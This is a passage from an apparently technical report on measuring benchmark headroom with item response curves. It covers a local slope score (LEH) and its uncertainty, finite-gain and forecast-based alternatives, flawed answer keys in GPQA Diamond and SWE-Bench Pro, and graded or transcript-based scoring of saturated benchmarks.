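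The networks receive only an arbitrary label for each item, not its text. Everything they learn about an item comes from its 12 answers and from what they share across items. There are 41,871 items, so about 500,000 answers have to determine about 167,000 item parameters, or three answers per parameter. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so on average about ten items share each pattern, and the answers give no basis for fitting different curves to them.

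PSN-IRT has no explicit prior. Instead, the shared layers, a small penalty on large network weights and the decision to stop after 30 passes through the data must keep the discriminations from growing without bound. Their effect on a particular item's discrimination is much harder to see than the effect of a stated prior on log a.

When Zhou and colleagues held back 20% of the answers, PSN-IRT predicted 80% of them correctly, compared with 71% to 72% for conventional ways of fitting the same four-parameter curve. But this accuracy is an average over all 12 models and all levels of difficulty, so a method could have high accuracy and still get the slopes near θ* wrong.

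To check stability, they retrained the networks on random subsets of the items and compared the parameters with those from the full set. The correlations were:

| Share of items | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Guessing floor c | Upper limit d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Zhou and colleagues take these values as a sign of stable estimation, which seems generous. Each item had the same 12 answers in both fits, so a stable method should give correlations close to 1. The correlation for discrimination even falls as the subset grows, which suggests that chance differences between training runs affect it. The test also uses the same 12 models in both fits, so it can't show how the estimates would change with a different 12, which is the larger worry for LEH.

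### Adding uncertainty to the 2025 fit

In the refit described earlier, Mandujano Reyes also estimated the uncertainty in the parameters with a Laplace approximation. This method centres a bell curve on the trained values in a network's final layer and sets its width by how quickly the fit gets worse as the values move away from the centre. Mandujano Reyes used one approximation for the abilities, with the items held fixed, and another for the items, with the abilities held fixed.

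The results were reasonable for abilities and difficulties. On 5,000 held-out answers, the predicted chances differed from the observed frequencies by 5 to 8 percentage points on average. When discrimination (a) and difficulty varied together, the gap grew to between 18 and 26 points. Mandujano Reyes therefore let only ability and difficulty vary, and kept a, c and d at their point estimates (single best values). This leaves out the uncertainty about discrimination, which matters a great deal for LEH.

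The analysis separated only 2 of the 66 pairs of models with over 95% probability. Its intervals may be too wide, but if they are even roughly right, we don't know which model is best, so we don't know θ* very well either. There are also few models at the top of the scale. Only three of the 12 had an ability above 3.47, with the strongest at 6.78, so each item has only three answers from that range.

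A hypothetical item shows how averaging over uncertain difficulties could cut the share of items with near-zero information at the top model's ability from 88.0% to 6.5%. Suppose the item has a = 1.5 and a difficulty 7 units below θ*. Its information at θ* is 0.00006, below the threshold of 0.0001. If there is a 1% chance that its difficulty instead equals θ*, in which case its information would be 0.56, the average rises to 0.0057, more than 50 times the threshold. A chance of one in 5,000 would still lift the item above the threshold.

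No model has answered anything new in the meantime. The item is still 99% likely to be useless for separating top models, and the average is high only because of the 1% chance that it is useful. The average also overstates what a single answer would add, because if a top model fails the item, the model may be weaker than we thought or the item may be harder. Allowing for this cuts the value to about 0.0029.

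Averaging LEH over uncertain difficulty can raise an item's score when we know less about its difficulty. With c = 0 and d = 1, the slope at θ* integrates to 1 over all values of b, whatever the discrimination. If we are quite unsure about b, the averaged LEH is therefore roughly the posterior density of b at θ*, and discrimination hardly matters. An item with a = 3 and a difficulty 3 units from θ* has an LEH of 0.0004 without averaging. The average is about 0.07 if the standard deviation of b is 2, and 0.08 if it is 3.

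For Fisher information, the same calculation gives *a* times that density, which favours steep items, whereas point estimates favour shallow items far from θ*. This may explain why the two versions can rank items in opposite ways. Mandujano Reyes found a rank correlation of −0.40 between them at the upper quartile of ability.

The average is still useful for some decisions. If 10,000 items each have a 1% chance of suiting the next top models, about 100 of them probably will, and running those models can show which. But the average shouldn't replace the interval, because for a single item, "almost certainly zero, with a small chance of 0.375" is much more informative than "0.004".

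### What a report of LEH should state

A table of LEH scores is hard to interpret without some information about the fit:

- **The calibration models.** This means their names, families and estimated abilities, and in particular how many distinct models lie close to θ*. Checkpoints and repeated runs of one model should not count as separate models.
- **The prior.** Refitting with a wider and a narrower prior on log a shows which scores depend on it. For a neural fit, the equivalents are the weight penalty, the length of training and several different random starts.
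- **An interval for each item or benchmark.** One way to get it is to resample the models, drawing whole families at a time, and refit the curves each time on a common scale. For a benchmark's mean LEH, independent errors in thousands of items largely cancel out. Errors in θ*, or from one badly trained model, affect every item and don't cancel.
- **Sensitivity to the model that sets θ*.** The scores should be recalculated with the second- and third-best models in its place, and again after a refit without the best one. Vania and colleagues refitted without their four strongest models, and the 75th-percentile scores had a correlation of 0.955 with the originals. Five test sets still moved by more than 0.02, including Quoref and HellaSwag, two of the three leaders.

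## Headroom beyond the best current model

LEH can't tell an item that the best model has mastered from one that it hasn't reached yet if both are equally far from θ*. The five example items (a = 1.5, c = 0, d = 1, θ* = 2) show the problem:

| Item | b | LEH at θ* = 2 | Success at ability 2 | Success at ability 3 | Success at ability 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.016 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
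| B | 1 | 0.224 | 81.8% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| C | 2 | 0.375 | 50.0% | 81.8% | 98.9% |
| D | 3 | 0.224 | 18.2% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| E | 5 | 0.016 | 1.1% | 4.7% | 50.0% |

Items A and E have the same score, but if the best ability rises from 2 to 5, the chance of success rises by about 0.01 on A and 0.49 on E. B and D also have the same score, but a rise from 2 to 3 increases the chance of success by about 0.14 on B and 0.32 on D.

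B and D do tie at ability 2, where their curves are equally steep, but B's curve is flattening there and D's is getting steeper. The slope changes at a rate of a × LEH × (1 − 2s), where s is the fraction of the curve's rise completed at θ*. This rate is −0.21 for B and +0.21 for D. Its sign shows only whether the best model is past the halfway point of the curve, which anyone who has computed LEH already knows.

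The tie matters most to someone who shortens a benchmark by deleting the items with the lowest LEH, because they would delete both A and E. Deleting A would do almost no harm, but E may be one of the best items available a few years later.

### Benchmarks that left the floor within months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1% as of March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives the best verified score as 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. Later in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

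*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard test setup by November. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an ARC Prize figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the same setup.

One benchmark barely separated any models in March but separated them widely by autumn. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores from 0.17% to 100% for models from September to November, although some runs used a setup adapted to a developer's own models.

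The Remote Labor Index gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Projects that nearly every agent failed a year earlier now separate Fable 5.2 from these other top models by about 20 percentage points. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 hardly improved on Opus 5.5 in some other benchmarks.

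These figures are benchmark scores, not fitted item slopes, so we can't use them to work out what LEH the individual games or projects would have had at launch. The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed, rather than counting right answers. The nearest thing to item-level evidence is that Opus 5 completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. Because every earlier model had the same result on those five games, a fit in June would have had almost no information for estimating their slopes.

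Part of the rise also came from the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game on which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning between steps and compress long histories. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When every model fails an item, the cause may therefore be the setup rather than the models' ability. But with the adapted setup, scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from the floor to the ceiling in about six months, so the benchmark may have been useful for testing the very best models only briefly.

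Both benchmarks were chosen as examples because their scores moved. Other benchmarks may stay near zero for years, and we can't tell from a near-zero score which ones will.

### In defence of a purely local score

Vania and colleagues intended LEH for near-future models, and the tie between B and D matters little when the gain in ability is small. If the best ability rises from 2 to 2.1, success rises by 2.1 percentage points on B and 2.3 on D. These gains differ substantially only when the next model is much better than the current one.

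A stronger argument for LEH is that a curve fitted only to failures can't reliably show where it will rise. Suppose item E has b = 8 instead of b = 5. Both curves would fit the models' failures almost equally well. Yet a rise in ability from 2 to 5 adds 0.49 to the chance of success if b = 5, and only 0.01 if b = 8. LEH is 0.016 if b = 5 and 0.0002 if b = 8. Both values are close to zero, which correctly indicates that the item won't separate slightly better models. Any score that covers larger gains in ability depends on where the curve rises, which the data leave open.

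Whole benchmarks have the same problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and benchmarks on one scale. They think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest, hardest benchmarks. Few models had done well on them, so most of the scores lay on the flat lower part of the curve.

I think this defence works for a narrow reading of LEH, in which a score near zero means "no use for the next small step", but it doesn't justify treating A and E alike. A chance of success can't exceed 1, so A can gain at most 1.1 percentage points, whatever the shape of its curve. E could gain 98.9 points, and our uncertainty about when or whether it will is a good reason to keep it.

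### Finite gain and remaining rise

The simplest alternative is the finite gain over a chosen step h, P(θ* + h) − P(θ*). Another is the total remaining rise to the curve's upper limit, d − P(θ*).

| Item | LEH | Gain for h = 1 | Gain for h = 3 | Remaining rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| B | 0.224 | 0.135 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.318 | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.224 | 0.318 | 0.770 | 0.818 |
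| E | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.489 | 0.989 |

Dividing the gain by h gives the average slope between θ* and θ* + h. As h shrinks towards zero, that average becomes LEH. As h grows without limit, the gain becomes the remaining rise. LEH and the remaining rise are therefore the two extremes of one family, and h sets how far above θ* to measure.

For items with the same a, c and d, the finite gain is largest when the difficulty is halfway along the step, at b = θ* + h/2. The gain is also symmetric around this point, which lies ahead of the best current model. C and D therefore tie for h = 1, and C and E tie for h = 3.

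Finite gain has a clear advantage over LEH: the gain between the same two models doesn't change if we stretch or bend the ability scale, because it is a difference between two probabilities. But it requires a value for h, and the order of the items depends on that value. B's gain is much larger than E's at h = 1 and much smaller at h = 3. Finite gain also ignores noise, so it doesn't directly show how many items are needed to confirm a difference.

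The remaining rise can be calculated without a forecast. With d = 1, it is the best model's failure rate, which we can estimate by running that model several times. However, it gives the same rank to an item that a model will solve next month and one that no model will ever solve. An item with b = 50 would have a remaining rise of almost 1. Estimating d could in principle fix this, but when every model fails an item, the answers give no information about d, the item's upper limit. If a fit sets d to 1 by default, an unsolvable item gets the highest remaining rise in the benchmark.

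### Averaging over a forecast

We can replace the single h with a forecast that assigns probabilities to several possible abilities of the next top model. For each item, we calculate the gain at each ability and average the gains, weighted by probability. Suppose the next top model has a 75% chance of having ability 3 and a 25% chance of having ability 5. For item E, the average gain is 0.75 × 0.036 + 0.25 × 0.489 = 0.150.

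We can average Fisher information, which also takes the noise in the answers into account, in the same way:

| Item | Average gain | Average information |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.146 | 0.078 |
| C | 0.360 | 0.258 |
| D | 0.431 | 0.447 |
| E | 0.150 | 0.217 |

D comes first on both measures, ahead of C, which had the highest LEH. B and E are practically tied on average gain, but E has almost three times as much information as B. Average gain measures how much the next top model will outscore the current one, so it is the better choice for tracking progress. Information measures how well the item will separate models close to the next one in ability, which makes it more useful for ranking several future competitors.

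A full calculation would combine this average with one over uncertain difficulty, in which the model stays fixed and the item's position varies. If b = 5 and b = 8 were equally plausible for E, its expected gain at ability 5 would fall from 0.49 to 0.25.

A weakness of this approach is that the result depends heavily on the forecast. Moving the 25% chance from ability 5 to ability 3 would cut E's average gain from 0.150 to 0.036. An analyst could make a hard benchmark look much more or less valuable by changing one debatable number, so it makes sense to publish the forecast and also show the result under slower and faster forecasts.

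### Comparing whole answer distributions

As an alternative to Fisher information, Mandujano Reyes points to the global information that Chang and Ying proposed in 1996 for adaptive tests. Fisher information describes how an answer distinguishes abilities that are very close together. Global information compares the full distribution of answers at two abilities, however far apart they are. Let P₁ be the chance of success at the new model's true ability and P₀ the chance at θ*. Then

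K = P₁ ln(P₁/P₀) + (1 − P₁) ln((1 − P₁)/(1 − P₀))

K is the average strength of evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one answer gives for the true ability over θ*. When the two abilities are close, K is about half the Fisher information times the squared distance between them.

| Item | K for a true ability of 3 | K for a true ability of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.082 | 0.188 |
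| C | 0.218 | 0.633 |
| D | 0.258 | 1.439 |
| E | 0.034 | 1.568 |

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a K of about 3. For a model of ability 5, we would need about two answers to items like D or E to reach these odds on average, but about 290 answers to items like A.

E beats D here even though D has a much larger gain. The current best model, at ability 2, solves E only 1.1% of the time, while a model of ability 5 solves it half the time. A single success therefore favours ability 5 over ability 2 by about 45 to 1.

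That strength also depends heavily on the guessing floor, c. If c were 0.25 for every item, a success on E would favour ability 5 by only 2.4 to 1, and E's K would drop from 1.57 to 0.30, behind D at 0.78 and C at 0.43. Estimates of c are unreliable for many items, and K is very sensitive to them when P₀ is close to zero.

Global information also needs a target ability and a curve that is accurate at both abilities being compared. The direction of the comparison matters too. If the model's true ability is 2 and we compare it with 5, K for item E is 0.63, not 1.57. To measure headroom, we would have to use only abilities above the current estimate. In adaptive testing, Chang and Ying's method adds up the comparisons over a range on both sides of the estimate, because early estimates are rough. Over such a range, A and E would tie again.

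### Where a forecast of ability could come from

All these measures except the remaining rise need some idea of how able the next models will be. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a possible source because it puts models from different years on one scale. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who treat a whole benchmark much as IRT treats an item:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

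C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A benchmark can therefore have a shallow slope even if each item has a steep curve. *A benchmark is a sensor* adds that spreading out the difficulties leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

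Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit didn't use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

Turning this into a forecast for a particular set of items would take three steps:

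1. Extend the trend in C to the date of interest.
2. Find models that appear both in the index and in the item fit, and use them to convert C into θ.
3. Widen the forecast to allow for errors in the trend, the conversion and the timing of releases.

If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were one unit of θ apart in the item fit, θ* would rise from 2 to about 3 after a year of progress at this rate, and to about 5 after three years. D would then be the most useful item for the next year or so, and E would become useful in the third year.

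For a whole benchmark, the index can give a finite gain without any item data. The current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, fits the same curve with Bayesian methods and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Here is what the curves imply for a best model at 150 and a later one at 165:

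| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Slope at 150, in percentage points per ECI point | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Expected score at 165 | 83% | 98% |
| Gain from 150 to 165 | 24 points | 26 points |
| Slope at 165, in percentage points per ECI point | 1.1 | 0.3 |

At 150, ARC-AGI has more than twice the local headroom of WeirdML. Over the next 15 points, which is roughly a year of progress at the earlier trend, the two gain almost the same amount. After that, WeirdML's slope is more than three times ARC-AGI's.

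The forecast has several weak points. The interval of 0.45 to 0.67 describes the average trend, but individual steps vary in size. GPT-5 was only 0.14 units above o3, OpenAI's previous best model in the fit, which is about three months of progress at the average rate. The index may also not carry over to the skill in question. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four abilities, partly because most people find abstract puzzles easy and expert science questions hard, while many models are the opposite.

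A recent case supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI, but their scores on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 differ by almost nine percentage points. Even a perfect forecast of the ECI would not have predicted that gap.

The index also depends on benchmarks that still have headroom. Epoch AI warns that scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of which model is more capable, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. As models approach 100% on older benchmarks, the index can place the newest models only by using benchmarks that earlier models could barely score on. If developers had discarded every item with a near-zero LEH, the forecast would eventually have run out of data.

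### Distance from the frontier in the "Benchmark Ceiling" model

The equal treatment of passed and unreached items isn't peculiar to LEH. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, built an economic model of how benchmarks lose value as AI improves. In the notation used here, an item's discriminating power is

φ(b − θ*)(1 − z)

The function φ is largest when b = θ* and decreases as b moves away from θ* in either direction. The other factor, z, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the item has leaked into training data or how much developers have optimised for it. A benchmark's validity is the weighted sum over its items.

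For items that share a, c and d, LEH is one possible choice of φ. Esposito and Zhang don't require φ to be symmetric, so an item above the frontier could lose value with distance faster or more slowly than an item below it. An item far from the frontier in either direction still contributes little, and they state that an item too hard for every model may not distinguish among models. Their claim that the useful signal moves into the "hard tail" of a benchmark therefore applies only to hard items close to the frontier.

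The leakage term does make the two sides differ. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy items are more likely to appear in training data, which would push A's value below E's even if φ were symmetric.

Their model also lets the frontier move, which LEH alone does not. With LEH as φ, item E's value would rise from 0.016 at θ* = 2 to 0.375 at θ* = 5, then fall back to 0.016 at θ* = 8. However, when they calculate how much to invest in a benchmark, they weigh its cost against its validity in the current period only, so they don't count how useful an item will become in two years.

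Esposito and Zhang also assume that harder items cost increasingly more to write. A developer considering only the present would write items with b = 2, the difficulty that separates today's best models, but those items have already completed half of their rise. If ability goes from 2 to 5 over the benchmark's life, an item with b = 2 gains 0.49 and one with b = 3.5 gains 0.81. Whether the harder item is worth its extra cost depends on how fast models improve and how long people will use the benchmark. Esposito and Zhang's model can't determine how much an unreached item is worth, because they assume the shape of φ instead of estimating it from answers.

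## When the score misreads an item: wrong answer keys, coarse grading and mixed skills

An item that every model fails is worth keeping only if a better model could eventually solve it. No model can reliably solve an item whose answer key is wrong or whose tests reject correct work, but LEH can still score such an item too high. LEH can also come out near zero on a task where the top models still differ. Both errors can arise because the fit uses only right-or-wrong results.

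### How a flawed item can seem to have headroom

Grading errors can be trivial. In one case from Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, a grader rejected "$4.00" because the answer key was "4". Suppose a coding task's tests reject half of all correct solutions, perhaps because they require a function name the task never mentions. Its true curve might have a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 0 and d = 0.5. A model of ability 2 would then pass 48% of the time, and no model could pass more than half the time. The true LEH at θ* = 2 would be 0.034.

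If we fit a two-parameter curve, which cannot level off below 1, to the answers of many models with normally distributed abilities (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the best fit has a ≈ 0.79 and b ≈ 1.6.

| Ability θ | True chance of passing | Fitted curve with d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 12% |
| 0 | 25% | 22% |
| 1 | 41% | 39% |
| 2 | 48% | 59% |
| 3 | 49% | 76% |

The fitted curve has an LEH of 0.19, more than five times the true value. It describes a fairly hard item that the next models will solve more and more often, but those models will hardly improve on it.

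A four-parameter curve can avoid this error by setting d to 0.5. But the two curves in the table differ by less than 4 percentage points between −1 and 1, where most of the models are. On average, one model's answer favours the true curve over the fitted one by a factor of only about 1.004, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 700 models. With 12 models, the odds would be about 1.05 to 1, which is too weak to show whether an item is hard (high b) or flawed (low d).

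*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning from Jiang and colleagues that even 30 respondents are too few to recover item parameters well. They recommend simulating answers from the fitted curves, refitting, and checking whether the refit recovers the original parameters. For flawed items, this would mean simulating some items with a low d and checking whether the refit identifies them.

A completely wrong key is less of a problem for LEH than tests that reject half of the correct work. If every strong model fails the item, the fitted slope at θ* will usually be close to zero whether or not the curve has an upper limit.

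### GPQA Diamond: hard items that looked flawed

The 2025 fit did include an upper limit, d, and seems to have made the opposite mistake. It placed the top models far above nearly every item, yet they still failed many GPQA Diamond questions. When b is low, the curve can fit such failures only with a shallow slope or a low d, and the average d for GPQA Diamond was 0.64. Zhou and colleagues took low values like this as a sign of flawed question design.

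If 0.64 were right, no model could be expected to score more than 64%, however able. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, has stopped testing new models on GPQA Diamond because the benchmark has saturated. Its results page, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions, as of September 2026. Most of the failures in the 2025 data therefore came from difficulty, not from faulty questions. Leaked answers could explain part of the improvement, but they would have to account for more than 30 percentage points for 0.64 to be right.

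Some GPQA Diamond questions are probably faulty. Land and Bikel flagged 6 of 165 (4%) as likely to have a wrong key, although they lacked the expertise to check them. LabIndex, a secondary source, reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions, or about 16, may be invalid. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's answers differed from the key on only 9, so if the estimate is right, they matched the key on at least 7 invalid questions. The model might have matched the key by luck, because it had memorized the key, or because the key was still the natural choice on a badly worded question.

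Hu and colleagues flagged about half of the items in the larger GPQA set, but two of their three groups were Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters. The flags probably reflect how such models handle very hard questions more than they reflect errors in the answer key.

Setting d too low makes LEH understate an item's headroom. Take an item with a = 0.86 (GPQA Diamond's average) and c = 0 that the best model solves 60% of the time. With d = 0.64, its LEH is 0.86 × 0.60 × 0.04 / 0.64 = 0.032. With d = 1, it is 0.86 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.206. GPQA Diamond already ranked first on LEH, and its true lead in 2025 may have been larger.

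### Using item curves to find wrong keys

With many more models, the upper limit d does help to find errors. Land and Bikel first estimated the abilities of their 114 models, using only items whose results broadly matched the models' overall order. With those abilities fixed, they fitted each item's curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. When d = 0 and the guessing floor c is above zero, the curve falls from c towards zero, so stronger models agree with the answer key less often. If the falling curve fits the answers better, the key is suspect. LEH is negative on such a curve because the factor (d − c) is negative.

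The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models, rated 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Excluding subjective items, it rated 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled. In one flagged item, about Japanese business etiquette, the answer labelled as better states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

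Land and Bikel also repeated the analysis with smaller sets of models:

| Models | Mislabelled among the 100 most suspicious items |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

With seven models, counting how many disagreed with the key worked slightly better (75%). A fit of 12 models, like the 2025 one, could probably still find blatant errors. But these are the 100 most extreme of 19,164 items, and a typical doubtful item is much harder to judge.

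The method can't distinguish a wrong key from a wrong answer that only able models tend to choose, so Land and Bikel treat the flagged items as candidates for review. It would also miss the coding task above. That task's pass rate rises with ability but stops rising at 50%, so the curve with d = 1 fits better than the one with d = 0.

### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether AI agents can make changes to real software projects. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew the company's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

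An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) judged broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. However, nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so some of those may also be broken. An independent audit of the whole benchmark, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two results are compatible because unsolvable is a narrower category than broken.

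The four kinds of flaw that OpenAI found would affect an item's curve in different ways:

- **Overly strict tests** reject correct solutions, which lowers d.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce. This also lowers d, unless a model guesses or remembers what the original developers did.
- **Low-coverage tests** accept incomplete solutions. This raises c if weak models benefit, or lowers b if only fairly able ones do.
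- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour, so a model that follows instructions closely may do worse than one that doesn't. The curve can then fall as ability rises.

Even if 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, 70% can't be a hard ceiling, because models had already reached 80.3%. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a vendor's blog post, attributes to OpenAI a "noise ceiling" of 70%, above which scores would be meaningless. To reach 80.3%, even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks therefore have a pass rate well above zero, and these are most likely to show false headroom in a fit with no upper limit.

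SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, has the same pattern. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that progress had slowed. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. These flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so if they were all impossible, no group of models could solve more than 84% of the benchmark between them. However, *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that the top ten agents together solved 91%.

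Errors in the answer key don't always change how models rank. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that when Epoch AI corrected those errors in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. Errors affect LEH more because it describes single items, and the errors tend to be concentrated among items that strong models fail. Anyone choosing items by LEH should read those with the highest LEH before relying on them.

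### Headroom that a pass mark hides

Changes that pass the tests can also vary widely in quality. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-generated changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. A task that every top model passes has an LEH near zero, even if one model's change is ready to use and another's is not.

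Dong and colleagues studied how much information right-or-wrong scoring discards. They rescored existing runs of agent benchmarks whose tasks produce a quantity, such as a speedup or a contest score. To compare the scoring methods, they counted tiers, which are groups of models that a significance test can't tell apart.

The clearest case was ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Its official contest scores split the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues counted a run as a pass if it beat the median human contestant, all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs passed, and they all got the same score regardless of how good their solutions were.

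Raising the pass mark seems an obvious remedy. Dong and colleagues tested it on 46 models released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later:

| Scoring rule | Tiers in the earlier top ten | Tiers in the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Beat the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
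| Continuous score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

With only 40 tasks, it is uncertain whether the later models form two tiers or three, but there is stronger evidence that they form more than one.

Item curves explain the pattern, because each pass mark turns a task into an item with its own difficulty, and raising the mark only moves the steep part of the curve. Suppose one task has three pass marks with difficulties of −1, 2 and 5, all with a = 1.5, and a model earns a third of a point for each one it reaches. With the lowest mark alone, the task's LEH at θ* = 2 would be 0.016. With all three, the slope of the expected score at that ability is (0.016 + 0.375 + 0.016) / 3 = 0.136, and it stays between about 0.09 and 0.14 from ability −1 to 5. The maximum slope is lower than the 0.375 of a single pass mark, but the useful range is much wider.

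Psychometricians have long used curves to model graded answers. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) cites Masters's partial credit model of 1982 and Muraki's generalisation of 1992. For graded answers, LEH is the slope of the expected score at θ*. The square of that slope divided by the variance of the score gives a corresponding measure of signal against noise.

For a quantity J where more is better, the continuous score that Dong and colleagues recommend is

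score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong reference, such as the median human or an expert's solution. A run scores 0 at the baseline, 1 at the reference and more if it beats the reference. Runs that fail a basic validity check score 0, and a cap of 3 keeps any single task from dominating the average. Credit above the reference is essential on ALE-Bench, where the top ten stayed in one tier when Dong and colleagues gave partial credit only up to the reference.

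Finer grading doesn't always help. On MLE-bench, which uses machine learning competitions, right-or-wrong scoring separated models into four tiers, while the continuous score separated them into only three because a few extreme results added noise. Many tasks also have no natural quantity to measure. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, 18 compare a quantity with a threshold. Samples of 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified contained no such tasks.

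Where such a quantity exists, models that all pass an item can still differ widely on it. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, making three attempts at each. On a task to speed up an investment portfolio calculation, every run by Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed. The median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two.

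### Evidence in the transcripts of correct answers

When a task has no quantity to measure, the transcript of a solution may still show how capable the model is. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, from October 2026, tested this on items that all the best models of the previous six months had solved. An AI judge compared pairs of transcripts, one from a newer model and one from an older model, and saw only correct solutions. The study used these comparisons to predict each newer model's ability, then checked the predictions against the models' results on harder items.

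Across 16 models, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 units of ability instead of 1.2. The baseline is easy to beat because every model has a perfect score on these items, so it gives each new model the average ability of the older ones and makes no allowance for progress. Predictions from crude features such as transcript length had an error of 0.86, so the judges did extract more than these signals. The judges' advantage was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

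The method failed when a new kind of model appeared. Among early-2025 models, judges calibrated on late-2024 models had a mathematics error of 0.24 for three models without extended reasoning, but 6.20 for five of the first reasoning models. They underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text cut the error only to 3.37. Good transcripts from reasoning models apparently looked different from those the judges had learned to associate with high ability. Transcripts can therefore keep a saturated benchmark useful for longer, but they are least reliable when models improve in a new way.

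### Requiring a model to be right every time

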